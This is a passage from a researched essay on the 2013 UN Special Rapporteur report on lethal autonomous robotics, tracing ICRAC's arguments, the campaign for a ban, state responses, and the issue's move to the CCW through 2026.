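Asaro's argument bears most directly on Heyns's mandate, which is about unlawful killing. In Heyns's summary (paragraph 90), the argument is that IHL implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, so every death that results from a machine's decision is an arbitrary deprivation of life. If Asaro is right, all killings by LARs violate human rights, however accurate the weapon is.

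Asaro (2012) gives the full argument in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He rejected the idea that distinction is a sorting rule that a good enough program could apply. For example, the Red Cross's guidance says a civilian may be attacked only if their act is likely to do enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to help one side in the conflict against the other. Applying these conditions means interpreting motives, causes and social circumstances. Asaro concluded that the law requires combatants to consider the lives they might take, and doesn't give them a calculation to perform.

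Asaro then argued that a commander may delegate that duty only to a responsible human subordinate whom the commander continues to oversee. A machine is not a responsible agent, so nobody can delegate the duty to it. He drew a parallel with the courts, where he regarded due process as a right to have people deliberate about one's case and to question how they apply the rules. An automatic judge would violate that right even if its verdicts were accurate.

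Asaro argued that a person who approves targets needs time to deliberate, suitable training and enough information, and must be accountable for the decision. A person's presence alone is not enough, because someone who presses a button to approve a stream of targets, without the time or information to assess them, may be "no better than an automaton". If machines became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, he wanted armies to use them as advisers.

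Asaro's argument is weakest where it moves from what the law presupposes to what it requires. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions wrote for human fighters because there were no others, but it does not follow that they prohibited anything else. Asaro acknowledged that mines, some guided missiles and some automatic defences arguably kill without direct human involvement in the decision. If IHL already required human judgement in every case, anti-personnel mines would have been illegal long before states agreed a treaty against them in 1997. Schmitt could add that a human does exercise judgement when the commander decides to launch the weapon. Asaro partly allowed for this difficulty by asking states to write the requirement into a new treaty.

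Asaro's reply to Anderson and Waxman is stronger. They had argued that a ban was unworkable because autonomous weapons would inevitably arrive in small steps. He answered that no technology is inevitable, and that when a series of acceptable-looking steps leads to an unacceptable result, that is a reason to look for a place to draw the line. He would draw it where a human is no longer "meaningfully involved" in each decision to use lethal force. Campaigners soon adopted "meaningful human control" as their standard.

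Heyns reported Asaro's legal argument without adopting it, using the words "by this argument". In paragraph 101, he also cited Asaro for the view that regulation should focus on intent or use rather than on the weapons themselves. Asaro saw this as a reason to ban the delegation of a decision, whatever device was involved. Heyns mentioned it while considering whether restrictions might be more appropriate than an outright ban.

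Amanda Sharkey (2018), whom the later list names as ICRAC's membership secretary, expressed some doubt about a related moral argument, that killing by machine violates human dignity. She pointed out that other weapons also compromise dignity, and advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on this argument alone.

### Who advised Heyns?

In his acknowledgements, Heyns thanked four people for their help with the report, along with the hosts of his two expert consultations. None was an ICRAC founder, but two of those he thanked appear on ICRAC's later list. Thompson Chengeta, who was Heyns's doctoral student, is listed as a member, and Sarah Knuckey, who helped to organise the New York consultation, is listed as an independent adviser. Without joining dates, it is impossible to say whether they brought ICRAC's views to the report or came to ICRAC because of it.

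A few other details hint at contact. Asaro may have sent Heyns his article before it was published. Heyns cited it as forthcoming, with what look like manuscript page numbers, and gave no web address, though he gave one for Schmitt's unpublished paper. In March 2013 Heyns spoke about LARs at a workshop in Birmingham run by Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that belonged to the coalition. His New York consultation took place in October 2012, the same month that ICRAC met its future partners in that city.

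This makes it plausible that ICRAC members spoke to Heyns, but it does not show that they did or that they changed anything he wrote. The "members" Wareham mentioned could equally have been from Human Rights Watch or another organisation in the coalition.

### The coalition and the report

ICRAC was a small group of academics, and the campaign grew out of its contacts with organisations with more lobbying experience. Altmann and colleagues recalled that Richard Moyes, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, approached them early on. He later became managing partner of Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty clause on weapons reviews. Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012 to discuss how its concerns related to IHL. The following month Bolton, Nash and Moyes, writing for Article 36, called for a "red line at fully autonomous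 targeting" and credited ICRAC's founders with urging governments to discuss robotic weapons.

At the New York meeting in October, these three organisations agreed with Pugwash, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi to campaign for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Sharkey had recommended this route in his 2012 article. He noted that coalitions of non-governmental organisations had helped to secure treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and that there had been little substantial use of either weapon since, even though the United States, Russia and China had not signed. He doubted that existing procedures would take effect in time, because an autonomous robot is not a weapon until somebody arms it.

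The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched at the UK Parliament on 23 April 2013. Heyns's report appeared online three days later, which gave the new coalition a UN document to promote. The campaign posted a welcome within a day. On 30 April it sent its members a sample letter asking foreign ministers to endorse the report's recommendations, including a national moratorium, and Germany and the UK were among the governments that replied. It also prepared a three-page synopsis, titled *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013).

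ICRAC was most visible in Geneva on 28 May, two days before the debate. In the morning its representatives joined Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada in a meeting with staff of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to discuss what the UN might do. Asaro and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch then briefed about 20 journalists for 45 minutes. In the afternoon the two men spoke at an hour-long side event attended by about 60 people, including diplomats from at least 23 states. According to Article 36, they argued for meaningful human control over weapons and, fundamentally, for human control over each strike. This was close to the position in Asaro's article and went further than anything Heyns had recommended.

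On 30 May Beatrice Fihn of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom read a statement to the Human Rights Council on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013). She welcomed the report, supported the proposed expert panel and urged states to begin a moratorium immediately. She also said that nobody could claim existing law was adequate without first having a public debate about the technology.

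ICRAC followed this in October 2013 with its own call, signed by more than 270 computer scientists, engineers, roboticists and other experts from 37 countries. They asked for a ban on developing and deploying weapons that decide autonomously to use violent force. Their reasons were largely Sharkey's. They saw no clear scientific evidence that such weapons could identify targets accurately or judge proportionality. The call gave the campaign technical authority that lawyers and peace organisations could not supply. It did not show what roboticists in general thought, because the signatories were self-selected.

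### A pause or a ban?

The campaign supported Heyns's moratorium as, in Fihn's words, a "first step towards a comprehensive international ban". Heyns himself left open what the eventual framework would permit. He put the burden of proof on those who wanted specific uses, which implied that some uses might be allowed. Asaro's principle excludes that possibility, because no level of performance would make up for the missing human decision.

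The difference had little practical effect in May 2013, when both Heyns and the campaign wanted states to stop and talk. It would have mattered if states had started negotiating, because a treaty that allowed autonomous weapons against tanks in the desert could have ended Heyns's moratorium and still have been a defeat for the campaign.

ICRAC's mission statement also included aims that neither Heyns nor the coalition pursued, such as limits on remotely controlled weapons. Altmann was still working on these wider aims in 2013. In a special issue on military robots that the four founders edited, he discussed a complete ban on new armed uninhabited vehicles, including remotely controlled ones, but conceded that it was unlikely in the short to medium term. Heyns covered drones in a separate report later that year. His footnote describing ICRAC as formed to promote a ban on LARs therefore fits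 the group's work in 2013 better than its founding aims.

### The dispute over the US directive

Heyns and one of ICRAC's members also disagreed about whether the United States already had a moratorium. The Department of Defense had issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. In paragraph 108 Heyns praised the directive as "imposing a form of moratorium", because it barred the development and fielding of LARs unless officials followed certain procedures. He hoped it would help win support for moratoria elsewhere.

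Mark Gubrud, then a member of ICRAC, had a mixed first impression of the directive. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) approved of the decision to class weapons that select and engage targets by themselves as autonomous even if a human supervisor can override them, and called this a conservative policy. He summed up the policy as letting machines target machines and men target men. Without special approval, the military could use fully autonomous weapons that fire bullets or missiles only to defend manned sites and vehicles locally, and only under human supervision. But he also noted that senior officials could approve weapons that select human targets, and that the directive included guidelines for this.

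By September 2013 Gubrud was much more critical. In *US killer robot policy*, which ICRAC posted on its website, he reported that a Defense Department spokesman had told him the directive was "not a moratorium on anything". The spokesman also confirmed that the directive's ten-year expiry date, which some readers had taken for a ten-year pause, was routine. In cases of urgent military need, officials could waive every requirement except the legal review. "Semi-autonomous" weapons needed no special approval, and these included systems that find, track and prioritise targets and decide when to fire, provided a human operator has selected the target. Gubrud thought a trivial modification could remove the operator. He concluded that the policy signalled "full speed ahead" to weapons makers.

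Gubrud was right about the directive's text, which set up a licensing system by forbidding weapons only until officials approved them. Approval could come at any time, without the international framework that Heyns's moratorium required. The directive also permitted testing and development that Heyns wanted states to suspend, or that his proposal would at least have slowed. But "full speed ahead" probably overstates the case, since needing an additional approval from the top of the Pentagon is a real obstacle for any weapons programme.

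The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) took a position between the two. In its press release of 28 May, *UN: Start Pursuing a Permanent Ban on Killer Robots*, it said the directive reaffirmed that a human should always be "in the loop" for lethal decisions. That reading is more generous than Gubrud's, but the campaign also complained of loopholes and waivers. ICRAC belonged to the steering committee behind the press release, so ICRAC's members did not all speak of the directive in the same way. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, but Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version did not radically change it.

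## How did governments respond, and why did the issue move to the CCW?

When Heyns presented his report on lethal autonomous robotics to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, he also presented findings on killings in four countries. He shared the debate with the rapporteur on internally displaced people, and each state had up to three minutes to speak. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Dialogue on Extrajudicial and Summary Executions*, India used its time to call his report on India's record biased. Many other states did not mention robots.

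Published counts of the states that discussed LARs vary. Wareham wrote of two dozen in July 2013, but the list behind that figure includes the EU, the UN's disarmament office, Iraq, which spoke about its death penalty, and Uganda, which spoke about displaced people. The transcripts contain statements by 19 individual states. Adding Argentina, which spoke for 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries, gives 20, the same total Wareham (2014) gave in *Report on Activities*. Even that is slightly high, since Sweden took no position on LARs and asked instead about Heyns's planned report on drones.

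### What states wanted

Pakistan went furthest, with its delegate wanting to "move beyond national moratoria" and have the international community consider a ban on using LARs. She argued that when one side's fighters face no danger, the result is "one-sided killing" rather than war. She added that developing countries had borne the brunt of wars since the end of the Cold War, and cited drones as an example of how hard it is to restrict a technology once armed forces are using it.

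Her precedent was the CCW's 1995 Protocol IV, which bans lasers designed to blind people. States agreed to it before such lasers had become established weapons, so it is good evidence that governments can act early. It is weaker evidence that they could agree on what to ban, because a blinding laser is defined by what it does to its victim, whereas autonomy is a way of controlling almost any weapon.

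Pakistan was more cautious when it spoke for the 56 members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, and asked only whether national moratoria would be enough. UN Geneva reported that "several delegations" had recommended a ban, but the transcripts show only Pakistan doing so.

Only two states, Sierra Leone and Cuba, clearly endorsed the moratorium. Sierra Leone repeated Heyns's wording almost exactly and backed the High Level Panel. It also asked whether using robots to kill untried terrorism suspects outside conflict zones might count as extrajudicial execution, perhaps the question closest to Heyns's mandate. Cuba's written statement did not mention the moratorium, so its support seems to have been a late decision. Algeria referred to the proposal and asked Heyns what else states could do, but did not say it would suspend anything itself.

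The panel had a little more support. Brazil, Sierra Leone and Switzerland backed it, and Switzerland wanted the dialogue to happen quickly. Austria called the idea interesting but did not think it belonged in the Council. Germany wanted great care taken over the panel's terms, and France questioned whether it was needed.

Only the UK declared that it opposed a ban. It considered existing international law sufficient and had "no plans to call for or to support" one. The United States did not comment directly on a ban or a moratorium. It praised its own directive and pointed out that some existing weapons already met Heyns's definition, such as the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, which can fire autonomously under human supervision. This was also a practical objection, because Heyns's moratorium did not exempt weapons already in service.

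France made the most specific promise about its own forces. It said it neither had nor intended to acquire robotic weapons that could fire independently, and that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire.

Most other governments wanted further study. China thought international discussion was still at a very early stage. Morocco wanted a code of conduct that balanced legitimate military needs against the right to life, and Egypt asked whether existing law was adequate. Russia sounded more worried than it would later. Its delegate said such machines could significantly undermine the legal system's ability to maintain even minimal order, and asked what delegating decisions to them would mean for human-rights doctrine.

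Some speakers treated LARs and drones as the same thing. Iran accused the United States of already using LARs in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and Cuba proposed looking at how many people drones had killed. The UK and US stressed that human operators control the weapons on drones. A Council debate on LARs could easily have turned into one on American drone strikes, which probably made the Council less attractive to the United States as a forum.

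### Which forum?

The EU agreed with Heyns that IHL governs these weapons, and concluded that they did not sit "squarely within the work of this council". It preferred the UN's arms control forums, and the UK argued much the same. That conclusion follows only if LARs would be used only in war. Heyns had opened the session with the example of a repressive government using them against domestic opponents, where human rights law alone would apply, and neither the EU nor the UK addressed that case.

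The American objection was more about who would take part. The United States said the subject went beyond the Council's core expertise and wanted a forum focused on IHL, with technical and military experts and the states that had autonomous weapons or were considering them. Anderson and Waxman had asked for something very similar.

France proposed the CCW as the forum, arguing that it would bring together the necessary legal, technical and military skills and involve the countries whose participation could make any new rules universal. Brazil also suggested the CCW as a place to discuss a future regime, but it wanted the Council to keep assessing the weapons from its own perspective. Wareham later counted six states as having called for the CCW that day, adding Pakistan, Switzerland, the UK and the US, but the transcripts do not show those four asking for it. Pakistan cited a CCW protocol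 as a precedent, Switzerland asked what form the debate could take, and the UK and US wanted a more suitable forum without naming one.

States had good reason to choose the CCW, because its members can add a protocol on a new type of weapon, as they had done for blinding lasers. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, cited the laser protocol in her statement to the Council to show that states can act before a weapon has fully emerged. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. It also deals with weapons in armed conflict, so a protocol might leave police forces free to use robots that armies could not.

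Unlike the CCW, the Human Rights Council could decide by majority vote and consider the right to life both in war and outside it, such as when police kill people at a demonstration. But it could not negotiate a weapons treaty, and the states most likely to build LARs were unlikely to accept its guidance on what their armed forces could buy.

At the start of the session, Heyns asked for both the disarmament and the human-rights parts of the UN to be heard, and at the end he repeated that both should deal with the issue. A joint process would have covered policing as well as war, but nobody at the debate proposed a way to organise one.

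### The CCW mandate

The issue moved to the CCW in less than six months. In October 2013, sixteen states supported taking up the subject there during the meeting of the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. France's disarmament ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed discussing it in "an appropriate disarmament forum". He was well placed to arrange this because he was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting.

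On 15 November 2013, states at the CCW meeting agreed to hold four days of informal talks the following May on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" replaced Heyns's term, "lethal autonomous robotics". Any member could have blocked the decision, so campaigners had not been sure it would pass. According to Wareham, 44 states had by then spoken publicly about the weapons for the first time that year.

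The mandate only called for states to discuss questions "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention" and for the chairman to write a report on his own responsibility. It did not mention human rights, a moratorium or a treaty. A state that opposed all restrictions could accept it without giving anything up, which helps explain why a body that needs consensus agreed so quickly.

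### The expert meeting of May 2014

Representatives of 87 countries met in Geneva on 13 May 2014, with Simon-Michel again chairing. Arkin and Sharkey debated on the first day. Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that well-designed weapons could save civilians. He still supported a moratorium until states had agreed what they were regulating and knew whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. Sharkey repeated his doubts that machines could distinguish civilians, and warned that nobody could predict how rival autonomous weapons would behave when they met. He proposed describing weapons by five levels of human control over targeting.

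Asaro spoke on the ethics panel the next day and asked states to establish a norm of meaningful human control over every use of violent force. Canada suggested that what it called the "ugh factor" might fade as people got used to civilian robots, and might differ between societies. Germany also accepted that moral attitudes change with technology, but did not want society to get used to the idea of machines deciding over life and death before it had fully considered the ethics.

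On the first legal panel, however, Waxman, Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva all thought existing law could deal with autonomous weapons. Pakistan remarked on their "unanimous view" that the weapons were not inherently illegal. The unanimity partly reflected who was on the panel, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that other lawyers disagreed.

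Heyns spoke on the second legal panel in a personal capacity, not as Special Rapporteur. He reminded states that human rights law applies at all times, alongside IHL. He also relied on the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no specific treaty rule does. He thought autonomous weapons were exactly the kind of case the clause was meant for. Melzer had already denied that the clause was a binding rule, and the United States had argued that it did not prohibit any weapon. But the Red Cross noted that the International Court of Justice had found it effective in dealing with rapid changes in technology.

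Heyns described meaningful human control as a useful starting concept. He told the disarmament diplomats that it was "equally important" to address the weapons in human rights bodies such as the Human Rights Council, and that every process should include more women and more people from the Global South. Mexico agreed that states had to consider human rights law, because they might use the weapons outside armed conflict. The United States maintained that international humanitarian law was the relevant framework, because it governs reviews of new weapons. That position is reasonable for missiles, but less so for armed robots that a government buys for its border police.

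ICRAC made statements every day. Heather Roff, a scholar Heyns had cited in 2013, said on the group's behalf that there are no unoccupied spaces. If she is right, this weakens Schmitt's example of a lawful attack on tanks in an empty desert but does not defeat it, because IHL does not require certainty that no civilian will enter the area. ICRAC also objected to German law professor Thilo Marauhn's view that launching an attack is the decisive moment for responsibility. It argued that the person who launches an autonomous weapon is handing over the final decision.

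Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban. Many more states spoke in favour of meaningful human control, but India and the United States hesitated to endorse the phrase, and US policy referred instead to "appropriate" levels of human judgement. In the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*, a US official called it premature to consider where the talks might lead, and Heyns said the concept of meaningful human control still needed development. Many states supported the undefined phrase, but they had not agreed on which weapons to restrict. Simon-Michel's report listed possible ways forward that included a pre-emptive ban and a moratorium on research, which Heyns had chosen not to restrict.

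Two days after the meeting, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the group had achieved the first part of its founding aims. The claim was fair, since the founders had asked states to start a discussion and 87 countries had now held one. But Sharkey quoted only two of the five topics on the original list: lowering the threshold of conflict and prohibiting autonomous weapons. The CCW had not agreed to discuss the founders' proposed limits on remotely controlled weapons. ICRAC's next goal was a binding treaty against research, development and production, which again went further than Heyns.

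### What happened to the panel and the moratorium

The High Commissioner for Human Rights appears never to have convened the High Level Panel. Wareham listed six expert meetings between the CCW's decision and the following March. Their hosts included Chatham House, the US Naval War College and the Red Cross, but not the High Commissioner. The campaign had hoped that a Council resolution in 2014 would put Heyns's recommendations into practice. Sweden, which traditionally drafts the resolution on his mandate, had promised only paragraphs on "the substance of the issue", and by then disarmament diplomats had taken over the subject.

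No state is known to have adopted the moratorium. The nearest equivalents are declarations of intent. France made one in 2013, and at the 2014 meeting the UK and Japan said they had no plans to develop such weapons. A government can change its plans without announcing it, and none of these declarations covered all the activities Heyns wanted states to suspend.

Heyns kept trying to involve the human-rights bodies. In his 2014 report to the Council, which was mostly about police use of force, he urged the Council to remain engaged with autonomous weapons, especially where they affected the rights to life and dignity. In his report to the General Assembly that year, he considered remotely controlled and autonomous weapons, including less-lethal ones, in law enforcement, the area that a CCW protocol was most likely to miss. In 2016 he went beyond his original call for a moratorium when he and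 Maina Kiai, the rapporteur on freedom of assembly, recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control in a joint report on the policing of assemblies.

The Council returned to the subject in October 2022, when it asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study the human-rights implications of new military technologies. The study resembled what Heyns had wanted from his panel, but it came almost a decade later and covered a much wider field. Negotiations over rules stayed with the disarmament bodies.

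### The position in late 2026

A formal group of government experts replaced the CCW's informal meetings in 2017. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. States frustrated with the CCW had already turned to the General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on the weapons in December 2023 and held consultations in New York in May 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

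At the CCW's Review Conference in November, any one state could block a decision. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol, but that during the final night the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. By 3:30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone, reportedly because Russia objected to both. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and the talks were behind closed doors, but the outcome is clear enough. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states gave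 themselves until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord and did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. Beatrice Fihn, who had read the campaign's statement to the Council in 2013 and later founded Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road".

Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. The General Assembly could vote to start treaty negotiations without Russia's consent. But neither Russia nor the United States would have to join the resulting treaty, and their participation was one of the main arguments for using the CCW.
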